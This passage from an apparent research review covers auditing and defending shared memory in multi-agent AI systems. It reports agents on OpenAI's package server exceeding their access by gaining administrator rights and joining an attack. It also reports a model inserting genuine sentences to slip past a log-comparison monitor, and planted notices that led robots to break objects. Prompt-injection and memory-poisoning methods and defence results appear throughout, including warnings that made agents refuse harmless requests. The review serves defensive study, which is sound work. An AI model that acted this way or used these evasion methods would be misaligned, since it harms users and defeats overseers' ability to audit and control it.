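To its credit, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and provided the larger set of transcripts after they showed that the first was incomplete. It had earlier turned down a broader request, saying the data would take substantial extra time to assemble. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators say that nothing important to their conclusions was removed, except where the report notes it.

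OpenAI was much slower to disclose the wiki activity than the Hugging Face attack. It announced its role in the attack on 21 July, a day after finding the connection. It acknowledged the wiki activity on 5 September, the day after the outside researchers published their findings. According to Nolan, unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

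OpenAI said in its defence that the wiki activity resembled misalignment it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such cases. It said it was "past time" to define one, in a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Calcalist notes that OpenAI didn't immediately explain what it had known or why it had waited. Mowshowitz calls the episode a cover-up, mainly because OpenAI's reply to a congressional letter on 31 August omitted the wiki, although he thinks one question clearly covered it.

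Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who found the wiki posts, doubts that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed them. Disclosure might have brought outside pressure to stop the tests. But OpenAI's own staff didn't stop the run, even though they knew by 27 June that agents were using a message board on the package server.

The law may not have required OpenAI to tell the public. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that existing US transparency laws wouldn't cover these events. The European Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report about the wiki but wouldn't say when. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the EU code OpenAI signed sets reporting deadlines, but not for this kind of event.

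## How should a shared store be logged so that it can be audited?

The log of a shared store should show who wrote each entry, where the information came from, which agents read it and what they did next. Software can link the records with hashes, short codes computed from their contents, so that an auditor can detect later changes. Linking them takes less than a tenth of a millisecond per event. Hashes can't reveal events that the software never recorded or false information that it recorded faithfully. In a September 2026 test, the hash checks passed on all 28 records that the logging software had falsified, but a second, independent log exposed them all. EU law will require automatic logging in high-risk AI systems from December 2027, but it doesn't specify which records an auditor needs.

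### From an auditor's questions to a log entry

In the website example, one agent wrote "Cause: 14:05 update" without checking the server logs, and other agents relied on its guess. An auditor would want to know who wrote the entry, what information the writer had, who read the entry, what those readers did next, and whether anyone has changed the record since. The table shows these as log fields, with made-up values.

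| Question | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Which entry is this? | Number, version, time | Entry 41, version 1, 14:32:07 |
| Who wrote it? | Agent, run, user | Agent 2, run 7, for the operations team |
| What did the agent write? | Operation and text | Added "Cause: 14:05 update" |
| From what source? | Tool results and entries it had read | Release schedule, entry 38 |
| Who read it? | Separate record for each reading | Agent 3 received entry 41 at 14:33:10 |
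| What did the reader do next? | Separate record for each action | Agent 3 added entry 42, a plan to reverse the update |
| Has anyone changed the record? | Hashes of this record and the previous one | 7c1e…, 09ab… |

The source field shows the auditor that agent 2 never opened a server log. Readings of entry 41 and later actions happen after the software has finished that entry's record, so each needs its own record that points back to the entry.

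The store's software should fill in the writer's identity, since agents may get it wrong or lie. On OpenAI's package server, any agent could post under any name. *Whose Credential Is It?* shows that correct names can reduce misuse when agents share login credentials. When each note named the credential's owner, agents used another person's account in 1 of 305 runs, compared with 92 in matching runs without names. Notes that named the wrong owner brought back much of the misuse.

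*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a fuller design. For every action, the software records what the model proposed, which automatic rules checked the proposal, whether a person approved it, what ran and what changed. It also records the sources the agent had read, the version of the code, and any agent that had delegated the task. It omits the chain of thought, partly because logging it raises privacy concerns and model providers may prohibit it. An auditor who wants evidence of an agent's motives would therefore also need the transcript.

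Separate fields make a log easier to search. In a simulated prompt injection, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the safety rule that had evaluated a destructive command. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 results, only one of them correct, while a search of the relevant field returned only that one.

### Corrections that keep the original

An append-only log keeps every record unchanged, so agents correct a record by adding a new version. When the expert in the lamp example changes its answer from 96 to 117, the log gains a second version that points to the first and to the critic's objection. The software can show agents only the latest version and keep the rest for the auditor.

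Correcting one entry doesn't repair the work that agents have already built on it. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment by Shang and colleagues (2026) in which an agent repeatedly turned its experience into reusable skills. Removing the harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance. Removing every skill that descended from them recovered more, but not all of it. To find these descendants in a shared store, an auditor needs a link from each entry to the entries its writer used.

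Append-only logs can conflict with a person's right to have their data erased. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes software that avoids this conflict by computing each record's hash from a hash of the content instead of the content itself. The software can erase the content, record the erasure and still verify the whole log. An auditor can still confirm that a decision took place but can no longer read the erased text. Unless the software mixes in secret random data before hashing, anyone with the hash can work out a short, guessable text by hashing likely answers and checking for a match.

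### A chain of three entries

An append-only rule doesn't stop someone with control of the storage from editing the file. Hash chains make such edits detectable. The software computes the hash of each record from its content and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is record i, hᵢ is its hash and H is the hash function. Most systems use SHA-256, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

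In a toy version that is easier to check by hand, each record is a number of lamps, and its hash is the last three digits of seven times the previous hash plus the new number. The chain starts from 0.

| Record | Lamps left | Calculation | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 7 × 0 + 240 = 240 | 240 |
| 2 | 156 | 7 × 240 + 156 = 1,836 | 836 |
| 3 | 117 | 7 × 836 + 117 = 5,969 | 969 |

An intruder now changes the second record from 156 to 180. When the auditor recalculates its hash, she gets 860, which doesn't match the stored 836. If the intruder has also replaced 836 with 860, the mismatch moves to the third record, where the auditor gets 137 instead of 969. The intruder can replace that hash too, and the chain will then look valid. Only a copy of 969 that the intruder can't reach would expose the change, so the latest hash needs to be stored somewhere else at regular intervals.

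Linking hashes is a much older idea than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to Haber and Stornetta, who used it to prove when a document existed. Schneier and Kelsey later adapted the method to protect a log's older entries after an attacker takes over the computer that keeps the log.

Recent tests on agent logs confirm that the method detects edits. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) edited, reordered, deleted and inserted records in 2,000 trials, and the software detected every change. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a design in which each record held only the hash of the one before it. The chain alone missed changes to the final record because no later record held its hash. Hashing the records again in batches caught these changes.

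The chain also failed to detect forks, in which an operator keeps two versions of a log with the same beginning and shows each to a different auditor. Both versions are valid, so the auditors can discover the fork only by comparing them or by checking a hash that the operator has already published. Bindschaedler and colleagues published one hash for every 100 events on a public blockchain, which exposed all ten forks they tried. They estimate the cost at $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-fee network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. They consider storage that nobody can overwrite sufficient for a company's internal audits. A blockchain is more useful when two organisations in a dispute have never agreed on a third party to hold the hashes.

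This kind of logging takes little computing time or storage. Nakrani's software took 22.42 microseconds (millionths of a second) per event, compared with 0.24 for adding a record to a list in memory, and checked a chain of 100,000 events in 1.21 seconds. The full system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. About one event in a hundred took much longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the software was preparing a hash for publication. These measurements come mostly from simulated work, but a call to a language model takes far longer than any of them. At the full system's median rate, logging the 2.7 million messages in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations would have taken about two minutes of computing time and 1.4 gigabytes, plus space for any long messages.

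### What a valid chain can miss

If agent 2's guess about the website is wrong, a perfect hash chain will still preserve it. The chain will also pass verification even if the software never recorded that agent 4 read the entry. If agents control the software that writes the log, they can record false events and compute valid hashes for them.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the last two problems on coding agents. (The benchmark is unrelated to the speech system Hearsay-II.) The program that runs an agent, calls its tools and passes messages to the model usually also writes the record of the run. The researchers added a hash chain to one such program, aider, and made it falsify its records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written, but the chain verified every time.

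Records can be incomplete even when no one has tampered with them. SWE-agent, another program for running coding agents, accepts only one tool call at a time. If a model sends three at once, the program rejects the reply and prompts it for a single call, but the record contains neither the reply nor the rejection. Such gaps appeared in 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent.

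Careful reading is a poor substitute for an independent record. When the researchers changed one item in each of 115 records, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49 percent of the altered copies and 5 percent of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85 percent of the altered copies but also 42 percent of the originals. Human readers, judging each record by majority vote, flagged 37 percent of the altered copies and 10 percent of the originals.

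Dai and colleagues' remedy is a second log, kept by separate software, that records the traffic between the program and the model, the processes the agent starts and the files it changes. Another program compares this log with the agent's own record. Anything that appears only in the second log was omitted from the agent's record, and anything only in the agent's record was invented or altered. With rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The second log needed at least 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checked, and 2.78 times in the form the researchers used.

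A model that knew the comparison's rules got past it by inserting genuine sentences from elsewhere in the same record. All 35 of these insertions passed because the software checked only whether each sentence had occurred. After the researchers changed the rule so that a logged sentence could match only once, all 50 new attempts failed, but the stricter rule also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one of the programs.

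*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that an operator's own log can't establish that agents always followed a rule. Suppose a company says that a person approves every email with an attachment that its agent sends outside the company. In one history, the log is complete and every such email was approved. In another, the agent also sent an unapproved one and left it out of the log. Both histories produce the same log, so no analysis of it can tell them apart. A separate record at the mail server could distinguish them, because every outgoing email has to pass through that server.

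Disproving the company's claim takes less evidence than supporting it. One email in the mail server's record is enough if the agent sent it and a complete, independent list of approvals has no entry for it. Zhao argues that if the list for that hour is missing, the auditor should call the case undecidable and name the missing record. Treating the gap as a violation would be a mistake, because a missing record does not show that the agent broke a rule.

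The server that holds a shared store's entries could keep one log and the programs that run the agents could keep another, so that auditors can compare the two. Investigators of the July attack similarly compared the message board with the agents' transcripts, a few of which contained altered tool results. The agents must not be able to write to the server's log. On OpenAI's package server, agents had gained administrator rights before anyone made a copy. Dai and colleagues prevented agents from writing to the log by giving the log writers their own database accounts and blocking every network route from the agent except the one through the logging software.

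### Checking each change before it takes effect

Software can also check an entry before it reaches the shared store. *PatchBoard* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents can't write to the board directly. Instead, the agents propose changes to a structured record, and ordinary software called the kernel decides whether to apply them.

At the start of a task, a language model drafts the record's structure, the agents' roles, the fields each agent may read or change, and the events that trigger each agent. The kernel checks this plan. It then shows an agent only the part of the record that its role requires, and the agent replies with a specific edit, such as adding a claim to a list. The kernel checks the edit's format and the agent's permission to make it, then applies the edit to a temporary copy and checks that the result still fits the agreed structure. If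 the edit passes, the kernel updates the real record. Otherwise it leaves the record unchanged and logs the proposal with the reason for rejecting it.

For each accepted change, the log contains the agent's name, the event that called the agent, the edit, a hash of the resulting record and a hash of what the agent saw. An auditor can replay the edits from the beginning without running the language models again. They should also be able to rebuild what an agent saw at any step and check the reconstruction against the logged hash.

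Zhang and colleagues tested PatchBoard in 630 attempts at simulated household tasks, such as cleaning an apple and putting it on a table. It succeeded in 84.6 percent of them. Flock, a blackboard system, succeeded in 61.6 percent, and LangGraph, which passes work between agents along fixed routes, in 30.8 percent. All three used the same model, Qwen-plus.

PatchBoard used 45,500 tokens per successful task, compared with 64,200 for Flock and 368,300 for LangGraph. Most of its advantage over Flock comes from its higher success rate. Multiplying by the success rates gives about 38,500 tokens per attempt for PatchBoard and 39,500 for Flock, so the checks didn't make the system use more tokens.

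In further tests, removing the structured edits or the limited views reduced success the most. The smallest views worked best, which suggests that agents did better without irrelevant entries. Limited views also help auditors, because fewer entries could have influenced each agent.

The researchers also introduced 200 faults of each type into PatchBoard and two simpler blackboards. The table gives the percentage that got into the shared record.

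| Fault | Plain text board | Structured board | PatchBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid format | 81 | 23 | 0 |
| Wrong location or type of data | 76 | 18 | 0 |
| Edit without permission | 68 | 52 | 0 |
| False claim | 70 | 66 | 43 |

PatchBoard stopped every fault that software could detect from an edit's format or the writer's permissions, but 43 percent of false claims entered the store, because a false claim can be correctly formatted and come from an agent with permission to write it. On a separate set of factual questions, PatchBoard was about as accurate as the other two systems, and Flock made the fewest unsupported claims. The log would show which agent wrote a false claim, but someone would still have to discover that it was false.

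### Provenance that survives a summary

Agents often replace long records with summaries, which can omit where a statement came from. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, studied summaries that make outside text look like the user's own history. For example, a web page might tell an agent to resume a workflow whenever it sets up a monitor. The agent's summary might then describe this as the user's usual workflow, and a later agent would have no reason to suspect that the advice came from a web page.

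In one test with a small Qwen model, 99 percent of the summaries of planted text gave it this kind of false authority, but only 8.3 percent of the planted texts led to an unauthorised action in the next task. An auditor who looked only for harmful actions would have missed most of the corrupted summaries, which could still mislead an agent later.

Asking the model to mention sources in its summaries didn't solve the problem. In another test with the same model, attacks succeeded 97 percent of the time when the summaries included such mentions and 87 percent when they didn't. Xu and colleagues instead have the software keep the source, trust level and history of changes in fields that the model can't edit. A summary can't raise the authority of a claim above that of its least trusted source:

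authority(claim) ≤ min authority(sources)

If a summary combines a web page with something the user confirmed, a claim that depends on both gets the web page's lower rating. Only a recorded confirmation from the user for that specific purpose can raise it. The software can also use these ratings to block risky actions.

The fields have to be reliable. When the researchers forged confirmations in 10 percent of cases, 8.8 percent of attacks succeeded despite the blocking. Their tests used single agents and didn't fully cover memory shared by several users, where many more parties may handle each summary.

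A summary can also make a claim sound more certain. Lin and colleagues cite work by Mao and colleagues (2026) in which agents' notes sometimes stated a user's claim more confidently than the user had. When the researchers edited the notes, the agents relied on the claim less in later sessions.

In the website example, the summary that cites three agents should therefore keep links to their original entries. An auditor who followed the links would find that two of those entries depended on entry 41.

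### Why readings need a log too

A write log can't show the full effect of a planted instruction, because agents may follow it without writing anything to the store. Suppose 100 agents share a store, and one entry tells them to copy invoices to an outsider. The write log shows that two agents repeated the instruction, while a read log shows that nine received it. Three of those nine sent invoices to the outsider but wrote nothing to the store. Without the read log, the auditor would have to examine every agent that hadn't repeated the instruction to find those three.

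To trace contagion, the auditor lists every agent that received the planted entry, then every entry those agents wrote afterwards, then every agent that received those entries, and so on. The list includes every agent the instruction could have reached through the store. Some will have ignored it, so the auditor still has to check what they did or rerun them without the entry. The same list shows which agents acted on a false entry before someone corrected it.

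Recording when each agent reads an entry also helps distinguish copying from coincidence. For the two mailboxes on OpenAI's package server, a complete read log could have shown whether the second agent had ever received the first agent's post. If it hadn't, an auditor could have ruled out copying through the store.

Logs can help an overseer estimate four of the factors in the reproduction number, R = k × s × r × a × w. A write log helps estimate how often agents store an entry (s), and a read log gives the retrieval rate (r). Combined with records of later actions and entries, the read log also helps estimate how often readers act on a planted instruction (a) and write it out again (w). The overseer could then judge whether the instruction was likely to keep spreading, instead of only counting the copies already in the store.

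A read log should contain the text the agent received, or a hash of that text that an auditor can use to check a reconstruction. Recording only the entry's name isn't always enough, because some memory systems return only part of what they store. In the MemoryDojo tests, Graphiti stored planted text but often left it out of its search results.

Read logs can become much larger than write logs. Ten agents that each read 50 entries create 500 read records, even if none of them writes anything. When every agent reads the whole board, as in LbMAS, the software can save space by logging the board's version once per turn. Read logs can also expose private information, because an agent's searches may reveal what its user is working on.

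Researchers have studied tools for this kind of tracing less than they have studied memory itself. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that research focuses more on storing and retrieving information than on controlling it or recovering from mistakes.

### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. This duty isn't in force yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, sets the starting date at 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I.

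Systems on the market before the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

Whether the duty to record events covers shared agent memory depends first on what the agents do. Zhao notes that an agent counts as high-risk because of its use or the product it belongs to, so agents that help with ordinary programming would probably fall outside the rule, even if they share a large store. The duty could reasonably extend to a shared store that forms part of a high-risk system. But according to Zhao, Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. It is therefore unclear whether an operator would have to log each time an agent reads an entry, or keep a second log outside the agents'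 control.

Technical standards may eventually fill in some of these details. In September 2026, an international standard for AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was in its final draft, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force requires agents' audit records to be tamper-evident. Zhao points out that this draft's minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient of an email.

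## Which measures limit the spread, and what do they cost?

Developers can intervene against a bad entry when an agent writes it, when another agent retrieves it or acts on it, or after it has spread. In a June 2026 test, signatures kept out every entry that an attacker wrote directly into the store. Random sampling held a false entry from a legitimate user to an 8 percent success rate, but needed ten model calls per question instead of one. In a 2025 study, warnings in agents' instructions raised the share of safe runs from 77 to about 87 percent, but agents also refused many more harmless requests. Giving each agent only part of the store limits how far an entry can spread, and an overseer can still read the whole store.

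### Checks on what agents write

The simplest check is a filter that reads incoming text and blocks anything suspicious. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection filters against attempts to poison an agent's memory. The best, PromptArmor, caught 68 percent of the attacks and flagged 1 percent of harmless texts. It caught 84 percent of attacks that contained a visible command, but only 43 percent of those that looked like ordinary facts or records of past work. Adapting it to memory attacks didn't help. Another filter, DataFilter, caught 23 percent of attacks and flagged more than half of the harmless texts.

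A filter can't tell a false company policy from a real one if both read the same way. Dash and colleagues therefore recommend precise rules about what an agent may store, instead of instructions to save anything "relevant". Plausible false facts entered memory in 8 percent of attempts with OpenClaw, a cautious agent program, and in 65 percent with HERMES, which saves more freely. A cautious agent probably also saves fewer useful facts, but these tests didn't measure that.

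They also suggest having software use provenance records to quarantine entries from untrusted sources. A claim from an email would then stay out of other agents' contexts until someone checked it. The delay is a drawback when the claim is true and urgent.

Another approach is to judge the writer instead of the text. Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, describes a shared memory that gives each agent a trust score. In the version that Bhardwaj tested, the score is

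trust = α / (α + β)

where α counts evidence of good behaviour and β counts evidence of bad behaviour, such as entries that contradict earlier ones or sudden bursts of writing. A new agent starts with α = 2 and β = 1, for a score of 0.67. If the score falls below 0.3, the software stops the agent from writing or deleting.

In a simulation with nine honest agents and one hostile one, the honest agents ended with an average score of 0.946 and the hostile one with 0.048. A "sleeper" agent behaved well for 100 operations and then wrote 100 contradictory entries. Its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249, only just below the threshold at which the software blocks an agent. If each bad entry added the same amount to β, the sleeper would have written about 77 of them before the software blocked it.

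The simulation shows how the score responds to evidence of bad behaviour, but in practice the software has to find that evidence. The score is also a poor guide to honest mistakes. An agent with a long record of good behaviour could copy a false claim from an email, and other agents would receive it with a high trust score attached.

Calculating the score takes little computation, but writes slowed when several agents shared the database. It accepted 204 entries a second from one agent and 25 a second from ten agents combined, because it handles one write at a time.

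### Limits on what agents retrieve

A store can also accept an entry but restrict who can retrieve it, by giving it a scope such as one user or one project. Ding and colleagues say that writing to a shared store should not widen an entry's scope. For example, if an agent writes a summary that combines an entry restricted to the sales team with one restricted to the legal team, only agents with access to both entries should receive it. As the leaks from governed shared memory showed, scopes protect entries only if every kind of search enforces them.

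*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) combines a filter on retrieval with a mathematical limit on how often a false entry can succeed. When an agent writes an entry in the normal way, the software signs it with a code computed from the text, the session, the time and a secret key. Entries without a valid code never reach an agent. In 15 scenarios about company policies, attackers who wrote directly to the database succeeded 93 to 100 percent of the time without this check and never with it.

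A signature doesn't help if the attacker is a legitimate user, or if an agent has stored a false claim it accepted, because the software signs those entries too. SMSR therefore reduces their influence by sampling. It retrieves the 20 signed entries closest to the question, picks five at random and has the model answer from them. It does this five times. Another model labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the system returns an answer with the most common label.

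Suppose t of the m retrieved entries are false and each sample contains k entries. The chance that a sample contains at least one false entry is

p = 1 − C(m − t, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With five samples, the chance that at least three of them contain a false entry is

δ = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

One false entry among 20 has a 25 percent chance of being in any given sample, which makes δ, the upper limit on the attack's success rate, 10.4 percent. In 450 trials, the attack succeeded 8.0 percent of the time. The limit assumes the worst case, in which the model gives the malicious answer whenever its sample contains a false entry.

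The guarantee holds only if the attacker doesn't have the secret key and the retrieved entries include no more false ones than the developer allowed for. The store also needs enough genuine entries on the subject. When it held only ten, the limit rose to 41.5 percent, and one false entry succeeded in 37.8 percent of trials. Finally, the labelling model has to recognise malicious answers. This condition is demanding, because a developer with a model that reliable could simply reject the answers it labelled malicious.

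The guarantee weakens further as false entries multiply. With two among the 20, the limit is 40.2 percent, and with three it is 68.4 percent. In the MemoryDojo tests, agents that followed planted text often wrote new entries containing it. Each copy could join the 20 retrieved entries, so the protection would be weakest once an instruction had begun to spread. Keeping the limit near 10 percent would require retrieving 39 entries if two were false and 57 if three were. Sharma leaves the extension to teams of agents for future work.

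The five samples need ten model calls per question, five to answer and five to label. Accuracy on ordinary questions also fell from 90 to 85 percent, because a random sample sometimes omits the entry that contains the answer.

Sharma also tested a method modelled on A-MemGuard, which asks the model the same question with and without memory and discards the memory-based answer if the two differ. It let through only 3.8 percent of attacks, but it offers no mathematical guarantee. It would probably also discard many correct answers about company policies, since a model without the memory couldn't know those policies.

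Voting can also protect a team when it combines its answers. In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, Wang, Chen and Gong (2026) present SecMAS, software that has several agents answer the same subtask separately, then picks the answer closest in meaning to a large enough group of the others. They report that it stopped every attack they tried and performed about as well as existing methods when there was no attack. It relies on most of the agents being honest. On a blackboard, honest agents may already have read the same false entry, so a developer would need to collect their answers before they read the board.

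### Separate model calls for two robots

When one model call makes decisions for two agents, a planted instruction can pass from one to the other without either retrieving it. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi tested this in August 2026, in *When Prompts Control Robots*, with simulated robots that had to put bread, lettuce and a tomato in a fridge. In the original design, a single call to GPT-4o-mini received both robots' observations and chose an action for each.

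The researchers added a notice to Alice's observations claiming that a mug and an egg were contaminated and that someone must break them. They then gave each robot a separate model call containing only that robot's observations. The table shows the number of runs in which Bob took at least one of the harmful actions.

| Who saw the notice | One call for both robots | Separate calls |
|---|---|---|
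| Alice only | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Alice and Bob | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Separate calls kept the notice from affecting a robot that hadn't seen it, but didn't protect one that had. The samples are very small, so a result of 0 out of 5 is compatible with a true rate of about 45 percent. Even if separation made no difference, there would be an 8 percent chance of all three affected runs in the top row falling in the shared-call group. Bob also took part in the harm in all five runs of an earlier shared-call set, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

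The robots also still shared a task plan and a memory. Nagaraja and colleagues tried 12 notices designed to get through these channels. None of the first 11, tried once each, made Bob do anything harmful. The twelfth was a warning that the egg was spreading salmonella to the food Bob was supposed to put away. It entered the shared memory in all five runs and appeared in Bob's reasoning in four. In one run, Bob finished its work and then broke the egg.

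Separating the memories might have closed this route, but the researchers didn't test that, and the robots would have lost a way to share what they had found. A simpler step is to reorder the text. When only Bob saw the notice, Alice never took part in the harm. Nagaraja and colleagues attribute this to Alice's observations coming first, which meant the model had chosen Alice's action before it dealt with Bob's. They recommend placing agents exposed to untrusted text last in any shared prompt.

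### Stored text can inform an action but shouldn't authorise it

In the invoice example, according to a stored note, the company normally copies invoices to an outside address. The agent can use the note as a reason to look into billing practices. But before an email goes out, the email software should check the address against a list that the agents can't edit, so that the invoice stays inside the company even if the agent treats the note as true.

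The robot study offers some indirect evidence for keeping authority separate from shared text. In three of the five runs with separate calls and a notice only Alice saw, the shared planner put harmful steps in Bob's subtask list. Bob ignored them each time and followed the original task description. The salmonella notice was more persuasive because it presented breaking the egg as a way to protect the food in that task. A fixed rule that Bob may not break anything would have applied whatever reason the notice gave.

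Software should also make its check at the moment of action. Ding and colleagues describe a system that rechecks the conditions behind an approval just before the action and blocks it if they have changed. For example, if a manager approved a payment on Monday and withdrew the approval on Tuesday, the system would block the payment even if the agent's memory still contained only the approval.

Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues reviewed, only 72 dealt with checks on whether a stored item may influence an action. They note that these checks usually examine the action and not the memory that led to it. If a false entry led an agent to pay an approved supplier the wrong amount, a check of the recipient alone would let the payment through. Stricter rules catch more of these mistakes but also hold up more legitimate work until a person approves it.

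### Teaching agents to be suspicious

Developers can also try to make agents reject bad instructions. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and sent one of them a message designed to make the laboratory's robot mix chemicals that would explode. Agents often passed the instruction on in their own words, so the agents could cause an explosion even if the one controlling the robot never saw the original message.

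The researchers compared two kinds of defence, a general warning in every agent's instructions and what they call a vaccine, a false memory of safely handling a different malicious request. Each came in a passive version, which only encouraged refusal, and an active version, which also encouraged the agent to alert others. In a separate test, they measured cooperation by how often agents accepted unusual but harmless requests. The table gives the average percentages for five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o.

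| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 87.1 |
| Passive warning | 87.2 | 52.3 |
| Active warning | 87.8 | 60.7 |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3 | 87.5 |
| Active vaccine | 90.0 | 87.6 |

The warnings made the teams safer but much less cooperative, while the active vaccine made them at least as safe without measurably reducing cooperation. Results varied widely between models. With either warning, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o never caused an explosion, but it accepted only 26 or 17 percent of harmless requests, depending on the warning, compared with 92 percent without one. The warnings seem to have made GPT-3.5 Turbo less safe, as its share of runs without an explosion fell from 86 percent to 72 percent with one warning and 67 percent with the other. GPT-4o mini caused an explosion in half its runs with or without the passive vaccine.

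These models are now old, and the attack had only one goal. Accepting odd requests is also a rough measure of cooperation, since a team might refuse many and still finish its work. A vaccine puts a false record in an agent's memory. Developers who use one should label that record in the log, because an auditor could otherwise mistake it for a real event.

Newer results suggest that security doesn't always reduce performance so much. SMSR lost five percentage points on ordinary questions, and SecMAS performed about as well as less secure methods. Hagag and colleagues, who varied agents' roles, connections and memory across six models, found no link between a system's security and its performance. They also found no design that was safe in every environment. The pattern of connections that was safest in one was the riskiest in another, so developers have to test a defence in the system they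 plan to use.

### Repairing a store after a bad entry has spread

Once an overseer finds a bad entry, the software can quarantine it by keeping it in the log but no longer returning it to agents. In the website example, hiding the guess about the 14:05 update would leave the notice to customers and the plan to reverse the update in place. Ding and colleagues describe a repair method that withdraws everything derived from a bad source and republishes only the parts that pass a new check. Agents temporarily lose some correct material, and the method works only if entries and summaries still link to their sources.

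Adding a correction can be quicker, but agents may not follow it. Ding and colleagues cite a study in which agents violated users' earlier corrections most of the time, even when the agents had retrieved them. Hiding the false entry is therefore safer than leaving it beside the correction.

Rollback returns the whole store to an earlier state. This is useful when an overseer can't tell which entries are bad, but it also removes any good entries written since then. It can't undo effects outside the store and may lead agents to repeat them. Suppose an agent pays a supplier at 15:00 and the overseer then restores the store to its state at 14:30. The agent no longer has a record of the payment and may send another request. If the second request is worded slightly differently, the bank's software may treat it as a new payment. Ding and colleagues say that systems should therefore keep a record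 of irreversible actions and reuse their results after a rollback. Only 27 of the 435 works they reviewed offered any form of rollback.

*Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a cure that spreads between agents in the same way as the infection. It uses the simulation from *Agent Smith*, in which a specially altered image spreads between agents in random pairs. The defence runs on only a few agents. When one of them receives an image that leads to suspicious output, it produces a harmless image designed to rank above the altered one in retrieval. Other agents then retrieve the harmless image and pass it on.

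Let ε be the chance that an agent with the cure converts an infected agent it talks to, and η the chance that an infected agent converts one with the cure. Wu and colleagues show that the infection eventually disappears if

ε > η

assuming that agents don't lose either image by themselves. This is why the cure has to rank higher than the planted image.

In tests with 128 agents, four of which had the defence, 0 to 3 percent were infected in round 50, compared with 94 to 99 percent without it. But most agents were infected before the defence cured them. By round 32, 84 to 92 percent had been infected at least once, and at the peak 55 to 78 percent were infected at the same time. With 16 defended agents, the peak fell to about 40 percent. If each infected agent could send an email or delete a file, much of the harm would have happened before the agents recovered.

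An attacker who obtains the cure can try to make a new image that ranks higher than the cure. When Wu and colleagues tested this, the second outbreak was smaller than the first. The defence made conversations repetitive, because agents kept retrieving the same one or two cure images, and it couldn't fully restore the information lost from their albums. All the tests used this one simulation and its small model.

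An overseer of a shared store could make a correction rank above the false entry in the same searches. Only the overseer should be able to do this, since an attacker could use it to push a false entry to the top.

### Let the overseer read more than the agents do

Developers can restrict what each agent reads while still letting an overseer read everything. They can divide the store into separate boards and let each agent use only the ones it needs. Whenever an agent writes an entry, the software adds it to that agent's board and to a log that only the overseer can read, so the overseer can see all the entries in one place.

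Splitting a common board into smaller ones reduces the number of agents a bad entry affects. Suppose one agent in a team of 12 writes a bad entry, and every other agent reads everything on its own board and has an 80 percent chance of following the entry if it appears there. On a common board, the entry affects an average of 8.8 of the other 11 agents. With three boards of four agents each, the average is 2.4. If one of the other agents on the first board can also write to the second, and copies the entry there half the time it follows it, the average rises to about 3.7, still less than half the figure for the common board.

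No experiment has directly compared all three ways of arranging a team, so the table combines results from different studies with reasoning. Each cell is marked to show its basis.

| | One common board | Separate boards and a full log | Private messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach of a bad entry | Every agent that reads it, without any copying (experiment) | One board, unless an agent copies it to another (reasoning) | One recipient at a time, but it can still reach everyone (experiment) |
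| What the overseer can read | All entries, but not messages sent elsewhere (experiment) | All entries, if every write goes through the logging software (reasoning) | Only the channels that someone records (reasoning) |
| Privacy between users | Weak (experiment) | Better, if every search respects the boundaries (experiment) | Weak if agents share too much (experiment) |
| Main cost | Long contexts (experiment) | Access rules to maintain, and agents may lack facts they need (reasoning) | Repeated work and more messages (reasoning) |

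The experimental evidence on reach comes from Lee and Tiwari's tests of full message histories and private conversations. The evidence on privacy comes from PiSAs, AgentLeak and the tests of stores that separate users' entries.

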